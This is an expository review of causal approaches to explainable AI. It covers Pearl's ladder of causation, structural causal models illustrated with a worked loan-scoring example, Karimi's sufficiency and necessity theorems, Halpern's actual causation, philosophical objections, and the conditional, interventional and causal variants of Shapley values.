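# Causal interpretability in explainable AI: what it requires and where it stands

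## The claim that explanations of AI must be causal

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a model gives the outputs it gives. Most of the successful models of the past decade are black boxes, meaning that people can observe their inputs and outputs but can't follow the computation in between because it involves too many numbers. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) traces the term to 2004 and its popularity to a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. That programme began in 2016 and, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), pushed the field towards post-hoc methods, which try to explain a trained model's outputs without changing the model.

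Three post-hoc methods come up often in the debate. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. SHAP gives each input feature a Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution to the difference between this output and the model's average output, over all the orders in which the features could be added. A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image that most affect the model's score for a given label.

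Researchers who want causal explanations object to all of these methods. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, write that traditional methods consider only correlations and so cannot show whether race or gender caused a credit applicant's rejection. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that post-hoc methods approximate the black box without reflecting its true mechanism. The claim that traditional methods consider only correlations is too broad. LIME alters inputs and records the resulting outputs, which is a small experiment on the model, and experiments are the standard way to find causes. But LIME's weights cannot show whether a change in the applicant's circumstances would have led to a different decision.

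### Where the claim comes from

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the mathematics of causal inference. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argued that learning systems which only fit patterns in data cannot answer questions about actions or about what would have happened had things been different, however much data they have. The paper mentions explainable AI in one sentence, listing it with transfer learning and lifelong learning as part of the problem of robustness, meaning how to keep a system working when conditions change. Robustness, Pearl wrote, "requires a causal model of the environment". This argument concerns machines that must cope with changed conditions, and it does not discuss how to explain to a person why a fixed model refused a loan. Moraffah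 and colleagues later read it more broadly, citing Pearl for the view that explainability itself requires a causal model.

A year later, Pearl (2019) gave explainability a larger place in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, naming it as one of three obstacles facing machine learning, along with adaptability and the understanding of cause and effect. Pearl claimed that causal modelling could overcome all three. The paper comes closest to arguing for this in a passage on mediation analysis, which studies the intermediate variables through which a cause produces its effect. Pearl wrote that finding these intermediate mechanisms is essential to explanation and requires counterfactuals. Pearl also stated limits that later citations tend to omit. The theoretical barriers do not apply to prediction, diagnosis or recognition, and every causal conclusion depends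 on whether the assumed structure is right.

Tim Miller, then at the University of Melbourne, reached a related position from evidence about people. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its central finding is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another that they expected. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. The contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. An explainer can say why a program labelled a picture as a beetle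 and not a spider by pointing to the six legs, without mentioning eyes or wings. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the same review, calls contrast perhaps its most important result.

Miller also found that people are dissatisfied with statistical generalisations as explanations unless a cause comes with them. This gives causal explanation psychological support, since it concerns what people ask for and find satisfying, but it does not settle what an explainer must know to answer them. Miller warns that a list of causes is not yet an explanation, because people expect someone to select the one or two causes that matter to them. Not everyone agrees with the finding about contrast. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no foil.

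### Three different claims

Writers who draw on Pearl and Miller often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

The first is a forecast that research will turn causal. Pearl ended the 2019 article by predicting that systems guided by causal models would become "the dominant paradigm of next-generation AI". The trade press has repeated the idea. *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, in Communications of the ACM, presents "Causal AI" as a path to explainability. The forecast depends on what researchers publish and what companies use, so it could fail even if causal explanations were the best ones, for instance because they cost too much to produce. Afroogh and colleagues accept much of the causal criticism of XAI, but they want the field to move towards having qualified experts test and certify a system's outputs instead.

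A separate claim, which we can call "the intervention claim", is that asking why a model made a decision means asking what would have made it decide otherwise. On this view, answering the question requires either an intervention (changing something and observing the result) or a counterfactual (working out what would have happened in this same case).

The world-model claim is that an explanation also needs a causal model of the environment that produced the data, such as how income affects savings or how a disease affects a blood test. Pearl's 2018 sentence is a claim of this kind. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, gives the strongest current version, with theorems meant to show that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for explanation. Someone can accept the intervention claim but reject the world-model claim, as a small worked example shows.

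### A loan application, step by step

Suppose that a bank's model scores applicants on income and savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves a loan at a score of 80 or more:

score = income + 2 × savings

Suppose also that, in the world outside the bank, people's savings depend on their income:

savings = 0.5 × income + personal term

The personal term stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as high rent or an inheritance. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use an example with the same structure in *Algorithmic Recourse*, with a salary, a bank balance and a fixed rule for granting the loan.

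Together these equations make up a structural causal model (SCM), which has one equation per variable describing how it arises from its direct causes and from unobserved factors. Karimi formally defines an SCM as having four parts: the unobserved variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; the equations; and a probability distribution over the unobserved variables. Here the model accounts for income, savings and score, while the personal term and whatever determines income are unobserved. A causal graph shows the same structure as arrows from income to savings and from both to the score.

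Unlike ordinary algebra, the equations have a direction. A rise in income raises savings, but a gift paid into savings does not raise income. Pearl gives the example that scientists long had no equation to express the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. To illustrate how they differ, suppose half of applicants earn 40 and half earn 60, and the personal term is equally likely to be −10 or +10 at either income. There are then four equally common kinds of applicant, since those who earn 40 have savings of 10 or 30 and those who earn 60 have savings of 20 or 40. The same figure, savings of 20, can be used in a question on each rung.

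| Rung | Question | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What do applicants score who turn out to have savings of 20? | All of them earn 60, so 60 + 40 | 100 |
| Intervention | What would applicants score on average if someone set everyone's savings to 20? | Half earn 40 and score 80; half earn 60 and score 100 | 90 |
| Counterfactual | What would one refused applicant, with income 40 and savings 10, have scored with savings of 20? | 40 + 40 | 80 |

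The first two answers differ because savings of 20 are a sign of a high income when the bank observes them, but not when someone has handed them out. Pearl writes the first question as a probability given X = x, and the second as a probability given do(X = x). The do-operator replaces a variable's equation with a constant. Setting do(savings = 20) therefore removes the arrow from income to savings but leaves the scoring rule unchanged. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes this as an idealised experiment that alters one factor and follows the change along the causal pathways.

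Answers from a higher rung of Pearl's ladder settle questions on a lower one, but not the other way around. In one of Pearl's examples, a shop cannot tell from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because past price rises happened under different circumstances. Experiments do not settle every counterfactual either, since researchers who have given a patient a drug cannot go back and see how that patient would have fared without it.

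Calculating a counterfactual about one person therefore requires three steps: abduction, action and prediction. For example, these steps can be used to work out what would have happened to the refused applicant, who had an income of 40, savings of 10 and a score of 60, if the income had been 50.

1. Abduction uses the facts of the case to work out the unobserved part. An income of 40 would ordinarily give savings of 20, and this applicant has 10, so the personal term is −10.
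2. Action makes the change: do(income = 50).
3. Prediction runs the equations again with the same personal term. Savings come to 25 − 10 = 15, and the score to 50 + 30 = 80. The bank would have approved the loan.

The abduction step makes the answer specific to this person. If everybody's income were 50, savings would average 25 and the average score would be 100, which is far higher than this applicant would have scored. According to Karimi and colleagues, the method gives a single answer when the analyst has all the equations, no hidden factor affects several variables at once, and the equations can be solved backwards for the unobserved terms. Otherwise, abduction may leave a range of possible values for this person's unobserved terms, and so a range of answers.

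### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose instead that we change only the income entry on the bank's form to 50 and leave savings at 10. The score is then 50 + 20 = 70, and the model refuses the loan, whereas the other calculation gave 80 and an approval. Both results are correct. The 70 describes how the model responds to a changed entry, and computing it requires no knowledge of how people save. The 80 describes what would have happened to a person whose higher income also brought higher savings.

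Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this distinction in their notation, using one set of symbols for the true features of a person or object and another for the numbers fed into the algorithm. The program is built so that its inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the true features. In the world, the quantity a model predicts may even cause the features it uses. To measure how changing an input affects the output, Janzing and colleagues need only the fact that inputs cause outputs. This counts heavily against the world-model claim as a general rule, but not against the intervention claim, since changing an input and rerunning the program is an intervention.

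A trained model is unusually well suited to causal study because anyone who has its files can read every equation in it. Karimi treats a neural network as an SCM in its own right, whose variables are the layers and outputs and whose unobserved terms are the particular input and any random element. The obstacle that Pearl describes for patients also does not apply. An engineer can run a network twice on the same input, change one number inside it the second time, and compare the results, and so can observe a counterfactual about a single case.

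Access to all of a large network's equations is not enough to understand it, because there are billions of them and none comes with a label such as "income". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to this problem, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher may find that activations, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer, predict whether the model will refuse. This is an association, and it does not show that the layer produces the refusal. The researcher may then intervene by overwriting the activations and find that refusals become more or less frequent. This establishes an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a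 model's safeguards. On the top rung, the question is which change of activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got through.

Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision. The difficulty probably lies in how people state such claims. Rerunning a prompt with a specified list of the network's numbers changed is simple, but changing the model's "honesty" requires knowing which numbers to change.

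Nobody has the equations for the world outside the computer. The 0.5 in the savings equation is made up, and a bank that wanted the real figure would have to estimate it from data and assumptions. Some of those assumptions cannot be tested against the data. Pearl gives the example of a drug and recovery from an illness, where gender affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. If this causal graph is right, researchers can calculate the drug's effect by estimating the recovery rate separately for men and women, then averaging the two according to their shares of the population. But observations of the three variables cannot confirm or refute the graph, because its arrows are compatible with any pattern in the data.

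Whether an explanation has to meet this requirement depends on what the person asking wants to know, which ordinary wording often hides. Moraffah and colleagues ask whether the system would still have made the same decision if an applicant had had different protected features, such as another race or gender. This could mean changing only that entry on the application form. It could also mean that the applicant had lived a different life, perhaps with another salary and other savings, in which case a model that never receives race as an input could still have given a different answer. An engineer looking for a bug usually wants an answer to the first question, while the applicant may well want an answer to the second.

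The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Carloni and colleagues point out that a "counterfactual explanation" in XAI is the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's output, which differs from a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. For the refused applicant, the XAI explanation might be an income of 60 with savings still at 10, although the SCM shows that an income of 50 would have been enough. Miller's foil is a third concept, an alternative outcome, whereas Pearl's counterfactual starts from an alternative cause.

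Afroogh and colleagues write that XAI by default explains "the model, not the world". Their loan example shows how easily a reader can confuse the two. LIME may mark age as important in a model that predicts default, even though age has no statistical relation to default. This can happen when age affects another input that does predict default, and the model uses age to subtract that effect. The explanation is accurate about the model, since a different age would change the score, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude from it that age makes people default.

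Afroogh and colleagues find it hard to reconcile the way people sell and use XAI with the defence that it only ever promised to describe models. Vendors offer explanations to doctors and lenders as grounds for trusting decisions about patients and borrowers, and words such as "reason" and "decision factor" invite those readers to infer causes in the world. This is a good argument for stating whether an explanation is about the model or the world, but it supports the world-model claim only for explanations that people will use to draw conclusions about patients or borrowers. Afroogh and colleagues doubt that causal methods can do much for these explanations yet, because deep learning involves so many variables that the methods' assumptions are often hard to meet.

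## Formal arguments that explanation needs a causal model

Methods for explaining AI often disagree with each other, and some fail sanity checks. Many researchers blame the lack of a ground truth against which to check an explanation. Karimi, who makes the strongest version of the world-model claim, argues that the causal model governing the system is that ground truth, though it is hard to find. Karimi supports this with a sufficiency theorem and a necessity theorem.

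### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi reduces XAI to six questions and assigns each to a rung of Pearl's ladder.

| | Question | Subject | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Why are the data distributed as they are? | Data | Association |
| Q2 | Which underlying factors produce the data? | Data | Association |
| Q3 | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Model | Intervention |
| Q4 | How do the model's inner mechanisms work? | Model | Intervention |
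| Q5 | Why did the model make this decision for this input? | Decision | Counterfactual |
| Q6 | Why would the decision differ for a different input? | Decision | Counterfactual |

An answer counts as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model (SCM) predicts. Answers about the data must give the right distribution and underlying factors. Answers about the AI model must give the right effects of changing its inputs or internal parts, and answers about a decision must give the right counterfactual outcome for that case.

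According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone with full access to the true SCM can answer all six questions accurately and completely. Karimi assumes that no variable causes itself through a loop, that no unmeasured factor affects several variables at once, and that the unobserved terms are well defined. In the proof, the equations and the probabilities of the unobserved terms together give the distribution of the data, replacing an equation gives the effect of an intervention, and abduction, action and prediction give the counterfactuals. The SCM has to contain the AI model as well as the world, and Karimi's proof includes the AI model's inputs, hidden layers and outputs among the variables.

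In the necessity theorem, Karimi concludes that someone whose causal model is wrong in at least one equation, or in the probabilities of the unobserved terms, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. Karimi argues by contradiction. Suppose that a wrong model answered every question correctly. If its error changed the distribution of the data, it would fail on Q1 or Q2. If the distribution was right, the error might still change the effect of an intervention. If those effects were also right, the error would change a counterfactual, so the model would still get a question wrong.

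### What the necessity theorem assumes

That "must" comes from an assumption Karimi states just before the theorem, that any two different SCMs under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi also defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true SCM. The theorem follows in a single step, because any SCM under consideration other than the true one then gives an incorrect answer to at least one question. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on whether the assumption holds.

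Karimi defends it using causal graphs that imply the same independences in the data, such as one with an arrow from income to savings and one with the arrow reversed. Observations cannot distinguish these graphs, but an intervention can, because raising people's incomes changes their savings only if the arrow runs from income to savings. This is a good answer for models with different graphs, but two models can share a graph and differ in their equations.

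Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, prove that such models can agree on everything. Their condition is that someone can relabel the unobserved terms of one model, one for one, so that its equations and probabilities become those of the other. Whenever this is possible, the two models give the same answer to every counterfactual question, and therefore to every question on the lower rungs too. The loan example from the previous section provides a simple case. Suppose we replace its savings equation with this one:

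savings = 0.5 × income − personal term

The personal term is still equally likely to be −10 or +10. The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 10, now has a personal term of +10 instead of −10. If the income had been 50, savings would have been 25 − 10 = 15 and the score 80, as before. No observation, experiment or counterfactual distinguishes the two models, but they differ in an equation, so by the necessity theorem one of them must fail.

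Karimi could reply that Q2 distinguishes the two models, since a correct answer to it must name the true underlying factors. But flipping the sign changes only how we label the personal term, and nobody's understanding of savings depends on that label. Karimi could also restrict the theorem to models that differ in at least one answer. The theorem would then be a tautology: to answer every causal question as the true model does, you need a model that does so.

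The longer proof in Karimi's appendix is more useful. It goes through the six questions again and describes what goes wrong for someone who has only the distribution of the data. For instance, two variables may be correlated because one causes the other or because a third causes both. This is right, but a person can know more than the observations without having the whole true model. The argument is also weak for Q3, where Karimi warns that a hidden factor might affect both the AI model's inputs and its outputs, or that the outputs might cause the inputs. These are problems for someone who has only a log of past decisions, but not for an engineer who can run the program on any input.

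Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and answers that the theorems describe an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier in prediction, which is the rule that would make the fewest possible errors if we knew the true probabilities. Nobody has this rule in practice, but real classifiers try to approximate it. The comparison reasonably defends using the true SCM as a standard, but it weakens the claim that the true SCM is necessary. To match the Bayes optimal classifier on a yes-or-no label, we only need to know which label is likelier in each case, so a model with badly wrong probabilities can still classify optimally. Similarly, an explanation can be correct even when part of the SCM behind it is wrong. In the loan example, applicants would score 90 on average if someone set everyone's savings to 20. That figure depends on the scoring rule and on people's incomes, but not on the savings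 equation, because the intervention deletes it. Someone who had that equation completely wrong would still get 90.

The two ideals also differ because researchers can measure a classifier's errors on new cases but have no record of what a refused applicant would have saved on a higher income. Karimi hopes that an explicit causal ground truth will give the field a way to measure progress. For counterfactuals about the world, this is possible only in simulations or other settings where researchers already know the equations.

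Answering a single question therefore requires only the parts of the causal structure that the answer depends on. Karimi comes close to accepting this, writing that how much causal grounding is needed depends on the person's objective, and that correlation-based explanations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies. Karimi also recommends partial and approximate causal models, because the data needed to discover a full causal graph can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

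Knowledge of the world can matter even for questions about the program. Karimi points out that LIME varies inputs independently of each other, so it tests combinations that may never occur, such as a very low income with enormous savings. If a model behaves oddly on such inputs, the explanation will describe behaviour that no applicant will meet. This is a real weakness of LIME, but avoiding it only requires knowing which combinations occur, and that is a question on the lowest rung.

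### What observations alone cannot settle

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) separately proves the sounder part of Karimi's argument, that observations are not enough. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any SCM, knowing every fact on one rung of the ladder leaves some questions on the higher rungs open, because a different SCM produces all the same facts on that rung but different ones on a higher rung. "Almost any" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The proof covers models without loops that have finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values.

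Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a medical treatment that half of all patients take. Half of all patients recover, and treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the cases. The treatment could have no effect, or it could be that every untreated patient who died would have recovered with it, while it makes no difference to anyone else. The records fit both possibilities equally well, but in the second, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

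A randomised trial would tell these two worlds apart, but it could not separate some others. In one, a treatment does nothing, and half of the patients recover with or without it. In another, the treatment saves the half who would have died without it and kills the half who would have lived. In both worlds, half of the patients in each arm of the trial recover. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial results therefore cannot show whether the treatment is to blame for that death.

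For XAI, this means that a method that learns only from records, such as which past borrowers repaid, cannot establish whether higher savings would have made a borrower repay, no matter how many records it has. Similarly, an outside auditor who has a log of a bank's decisions but no access to its model cannot establish whether higher savings would have changed the model's decision. The bank's own engineers can, because they have the model and, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, anyone who has the mechanisms can compute any causal fact directly.

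The theorem shows that we need some causal assumptions, but we don't always need a full SCM. If no unobserved factor affects more than one variable, Bareinboim and colleagues show that the causal graph and observational data together fix the result of every intervention:

P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ), over all variables that the intervention does not set

In words, we multiply together the probability of each variable given its direct causes, leaving out the variables that the intervention sets. This calculation does not use the equations themselves.

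Counterfactuals require further assumptions. Chen and Du give one set of conditions, for continuous variables, under which observational data determine the answer to every counterfactual question. The analyst must know the causal order of the variables, the unobserved terms must be independent of each other, and each variable must always rise, or always fall, as its own unobserved term rises. Savings meet this last condition in the loan example because they always rise with the personal term. This kind of condition also rules out the example of the treatment that saves some patients and kills others, where the same hidden trait helps people who take the treatment and harms people who don't. The trial results in that example were identical with and without such a trait, so the analyst has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the subject.

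### Explanations that people can act on

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) asks what it would take for a person to act safely on an explanation they receive. In one example, bank customers with very large savings take out a safety deposit box, so every applicant with a box gets a loan. "Applicants with a deposit box are approved" is then always true, but it would be absurd to advise anyone to rent a box to get a loan.

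Beckers defines two kinds of explanation that avoid this, assuming perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model. A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee an output, but "guarantee" is hard to define. The refused applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 10, and we can assume that the personal term is known to be −10. An income of 50 would guarantee approval if nobody interfered with anything else, because savings would rise to 15 and the score to 80. Beckers calls this weak sufficiency. But an applicant who hears only that an income of 50 is enough might get the pay rise, spend 5 of the savings, and be refused with a score of 70. Direct sufficiency is stricter and requires the output to follow whatever happens to the other variables. Savings of 40 would meet this standard, since they bring the score to at least 80 at any income.

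Insisting on direct sufficiency would rule out a lot of useful advice. Beckers instead requires a sufficient explanation to specify both the values that guarantee the output and the variables that nobody may interfere with. For this applicant, an income of 50 with a personal term of −10 guarantees approval as long as nobody interferes with savings, which those two values determine.

A counterfactual explanation combines two sufficient explanations, one for the actual output and one for a different output, which differ only in the values that the explanation is about. Having an income of 40 rather than 50 explains the refusal, given the personal term and provided that savings rise with income as usual. Having an income of 40 rather than 60 also explains it, if savings stay fixed at 10. The earlier calculations gave both 50 and 60 as the income this applicant needed, and Beckers's definition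 accepts both, each with its own condition. The applicant can then see that an income of 50 would not be enough if they plan to spend the extra savings.

Beckers also defines an actual cause, meaning something that brought about an outcome. It must be part of a good sufficient explanation, and there must be at least one alternative value that would not have made that explanation better. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out, and the building survives. The fire guarantees the building's survival as long as the sprinklers work. But the only alternative is having no fire, which would guarantee survival without relying on the sprinklers and so make a better explanation. The fire is therefore not an actual cause of the survival.

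Many XAI methods ignore the causal model and assume that no input affects another. Beckers proves that under this assumption the different kinds of sufficiency become equivalent, as do the different kinds of counterfactual dependence and of causation. Beckers presents this as a severe limitation, because features of the real world do affect each other. But the entries on an application form do not, so the simpler definitions work just as well for questions about the program that reads the form. Beckers accepts that feature attribution is appropriate for explaining the model's behaviour, and asks for a causal model of the world only when people will act on the explanation.

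### The cost of finding the cause

Even with a complete causal model, working out what caused a particular outcome can take a very long time. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, explain why with the example of a bank that refuses all women and checks only men's credit. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. Her gender seems to be the cause, since nobody looked at her credit. But if she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her, and if her credit had been good, it would still have refused her as a woman. Changing either fact alone makes no difference, so a simple counterfactual test finds no cause.

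The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation solves this by letting us hold other facts of the case fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. No fact we could hold fixed makes her credit matter in the same way, so her gender is the cause.

An exact search is difficult because we don't know in advance which facts to hold fixed. Each variable may be part of the suspected cause, held fixed, or neither. With 17 variables, there are 3¹⁷ (about 129 million) ways to assign these roles, and we may have to try several alternative values for each. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, with a 60-minute limit on cheap hardware, the exact method timed out at 17 variables.

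Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that averages over possible causes and sets of fixed facts, which they estimate by random sampling. In the same tests, the method's limit was between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the setup, and it identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when something is an actual cause by Halpern's definition. They do not prove a new lower bound on the computation required, and they state that sampling does not improve how that computation grows with the size of the problem. If only one rare set of fixed facts reveals a cause, finding it by sampling can take as much computation as searching through every set. The method is a large improvement in practice, but 89 variables is far fewer than the billions of numbers in a language model, and the method requires a full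 probabilistic causal model as input.

Alice's case also shows that testing a program's inputs and outputs is not always enough to find the cause of a decision. Suppose a second bank checks everybody's credit first, refuses those who fail, and then refuses any remaining women. It would accept and refuse the same people as the first bank, but Alice's bad credit would now be the cause of her refusal, because the bank would refuse her before considering her gender. To tell the two banks apart, we have to look at the steps inside the procedure. This supports using causal models of AI systems themselves, and it requires no causal model of the world outside them.

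### Objections from philosophy

Naming the one factor that caused a decision is not always the most helpful explanation. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a system that rejects a loan applicant because of a short employment contract, but would have rejected them anyway because of their ethnicity. The contract may well be the cause of the rejection, but an explanation that mentions only the contract hides the discrimination and wrongly suggests that a longer contract would help. McDonnell recommends asking why the system rejected the applicant rather than accepting them, because the answer must include everything that would need to change. For Alice, that would be both her gender and her credit. Halpern's definition is better for identifying what to blame for a past decision, while McDonnell's question is more useful to someone who wants a different decision.

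McDonnell also notes that philosophers still disagree about what makes something an explanation, and uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show how much depends on wording. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, and she pecks at a scarlet patch. "Because it was scarlet" suggests that crimson would not have worked, while "because it was coloured" suggests that blue would have. "Because it was red" is best, although all three descriptions are true of the patch. This challenges the idea that the true SCM is sufficient for explanation, since a person could know every causal fact about Sophie and still choose the wrong description. Karimi largely agrees, writing that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use. The sufficiency theorem guarantees accurate and complete answers, but these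 can still be useless to the person who asked.

McDonnell favours causal explanations and directs readers to Pearl's methods. Other philosophers hold that some good explanations are not causal. In Marc Lange's example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three, a fact of arithmetic that causes nothing. Machine learning has similar cases. If a model adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off, as the bank's does, no set of weights will make it approve exactly those applicants who have one of two features but not both. That fact fully explains why training the model to do this fails, without any account of how the weights changed during training.

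The claim that all explanation is causal looks too strong, because this answer relies on a mathematical fact that no one could change, and it would be hard to find an intervention that corresponds to that fact. A defender of the intervention claim can rightly point out that the answer also tells the engineer that a different type of model would have made a difference, but the mathematical fact is still what explains the result. The causal claim remains plausible for most questions about individual decisions, where an applicant or an engineer wants to know which changeable facts mattered.

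Karimi discusses a further objection, that explanations are causal but SCMs may be the wrong way to represent them. People understand the physical world in terms of objects and forces, and ask, for example, what would have happened if an object had not been there. An SCM has a fixed list of variables, and removing an object is hard to express as giving one of them a new value. Questions about what a reasonable person would have done are even harder to express. Karimi suggests adding more abstract layers to SCMs, but accepts that this research is unfinished and that a different framework may be necessary. The objection barely weakens the intervention claim, since deleting a ball from a physics simulation and running it again is still an intervention. It is more serious for the necessity theorem, which is specifically about SCMs, and Karimi writes elsewhere in the paper that SCMs are only one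 principled framework for answering causal questions.

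## Scoring the inputs to a decision with a causal graph

Feature attribution gives each input to a decision a score for how much it contributed. SHAP and many later methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

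where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Here v(S) stands for the model's output when we know only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in that output when we also learn input i, and the first is the share of all orderings in which the inputs in S come first and i comes next. The scores add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output.

The formula does not define v(S). A program that expects income and savings will not run on income alone, so someone has to choose what to use for savings, and the scores depend on that choice.

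### Three ways to fill in a missing input

Suppose we know that an applicant's income is 40. Conditional Shapley values take the missing savings from other applicants who also earn 40. Writing E for an average and x_S for the known values, this is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional Shapley values keep the income entry at 40 but draw the savings from all applicants, whatever they earn:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

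Causal Shapley values, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the average output if someone set the applicant's income to 40 in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Savings then vary with the income, because income affects savings. If we knew the savings and not the income, we would draw the income from all applicants, because savings do not affect income. The names are confusing because "interventional" here refers only to changing the program's entries. Heskes and colleagues chose "causal" for interventions in the world because "interventional" was already in use.

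An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how much the versions can differ. A model takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1 without using x2. The inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. We want to explain why the model outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

The average output is 0.5 when we know neither input, and 1 when we know x1 alone or both inputs. The versions differ only in the output when we know x2 alone. We can learn the two inputs in either order, so the score of x2 is the average of the change from 0.5 when we learn it first and the change when we learn it second, which is zero. The score of x1 is the rest of the total change of 0.5.

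| Version | Output with only x2 known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if x1 causes x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if x2 causes x1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each row correctly measures something different. Conditional values measure how much we learn about the output from knowing each input, and x2 is enough to determine the output because it always equals x1. Interventional values measure how much each value entered into the program affects its output, and x2 has no effect because the program never uses it. Causal values measure how much the output would change if someone changed the feature in the world. If x2 causes x1, changing x2 changes the output through x1. Heskes and colleagues split their scores into direct and indirect effects, and here the whole 0.25 for x2 is indirect.

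### The dispute over impossible inputs

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined it with conditional averages, but its software approximated them with interventional averages, which are much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because the interventional averages were already the right quantity. With conditional averages, an input can get a nonzero score even when the program does not use it.

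They also ran tests on linear models, defining an input's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. In 1,000 random cases with three inputs, further cases with ten, and 1,000 more with features from smartphone movement data, interventional scores came closer to this contribution than conditional scores did. But for a linear model, interventional Shapley values equal this contribution exactly, as a line of algebra shows. The tests therefore measured how well the software estimates those values, and they cannot show which definition is better.

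Critics object that interventional values rely on inputs that could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, where the method may combine a marital status of "never married" with the relationship "husband". A model has seen nothing like this in training, so its output for such an input may be meaningless. Karimi makes the same complaint about LIME, as discussed in the previous section.

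In the worked example, getting 0.5 for x2 alone requires running the program on x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, a combination that never occurs. A second program that outputs x2 and ignores x1 would agree with the first on every case that can occur, so its conditional values would be the same, but its interventional values for x1 and x2 would be swapped. An engineer who worries that the link between the inputs might break needs to know which program the bank is running, but someone who wants to understand decisions about real applicants may not care. Interventional values are better for checking which entries a program uses, but they are hard to trust if the model behaves erratically on strange inputs.

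More data will not settle this dispute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that the conditional and interventional versions agree only when the inputs are independent. It concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions and proposes a checklist of the choices that researchers should report.

### Putting a causal order into the scores

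Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional averages but use only orderings in which known causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1 in the worked example, x2 always comes first, so it gets the full 0.5 and x1 gets 0. The analyst needs only a partial causal order, such as age before education, not a complete causal graph.

One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The causal ordering placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value across the data but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. That is a large share, because always guessing the larger class would already give 76% accuracy. The ordinary Shapley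 values had assigned much of this contribution to features that sex helps to predict, such as occupation and hours worked.

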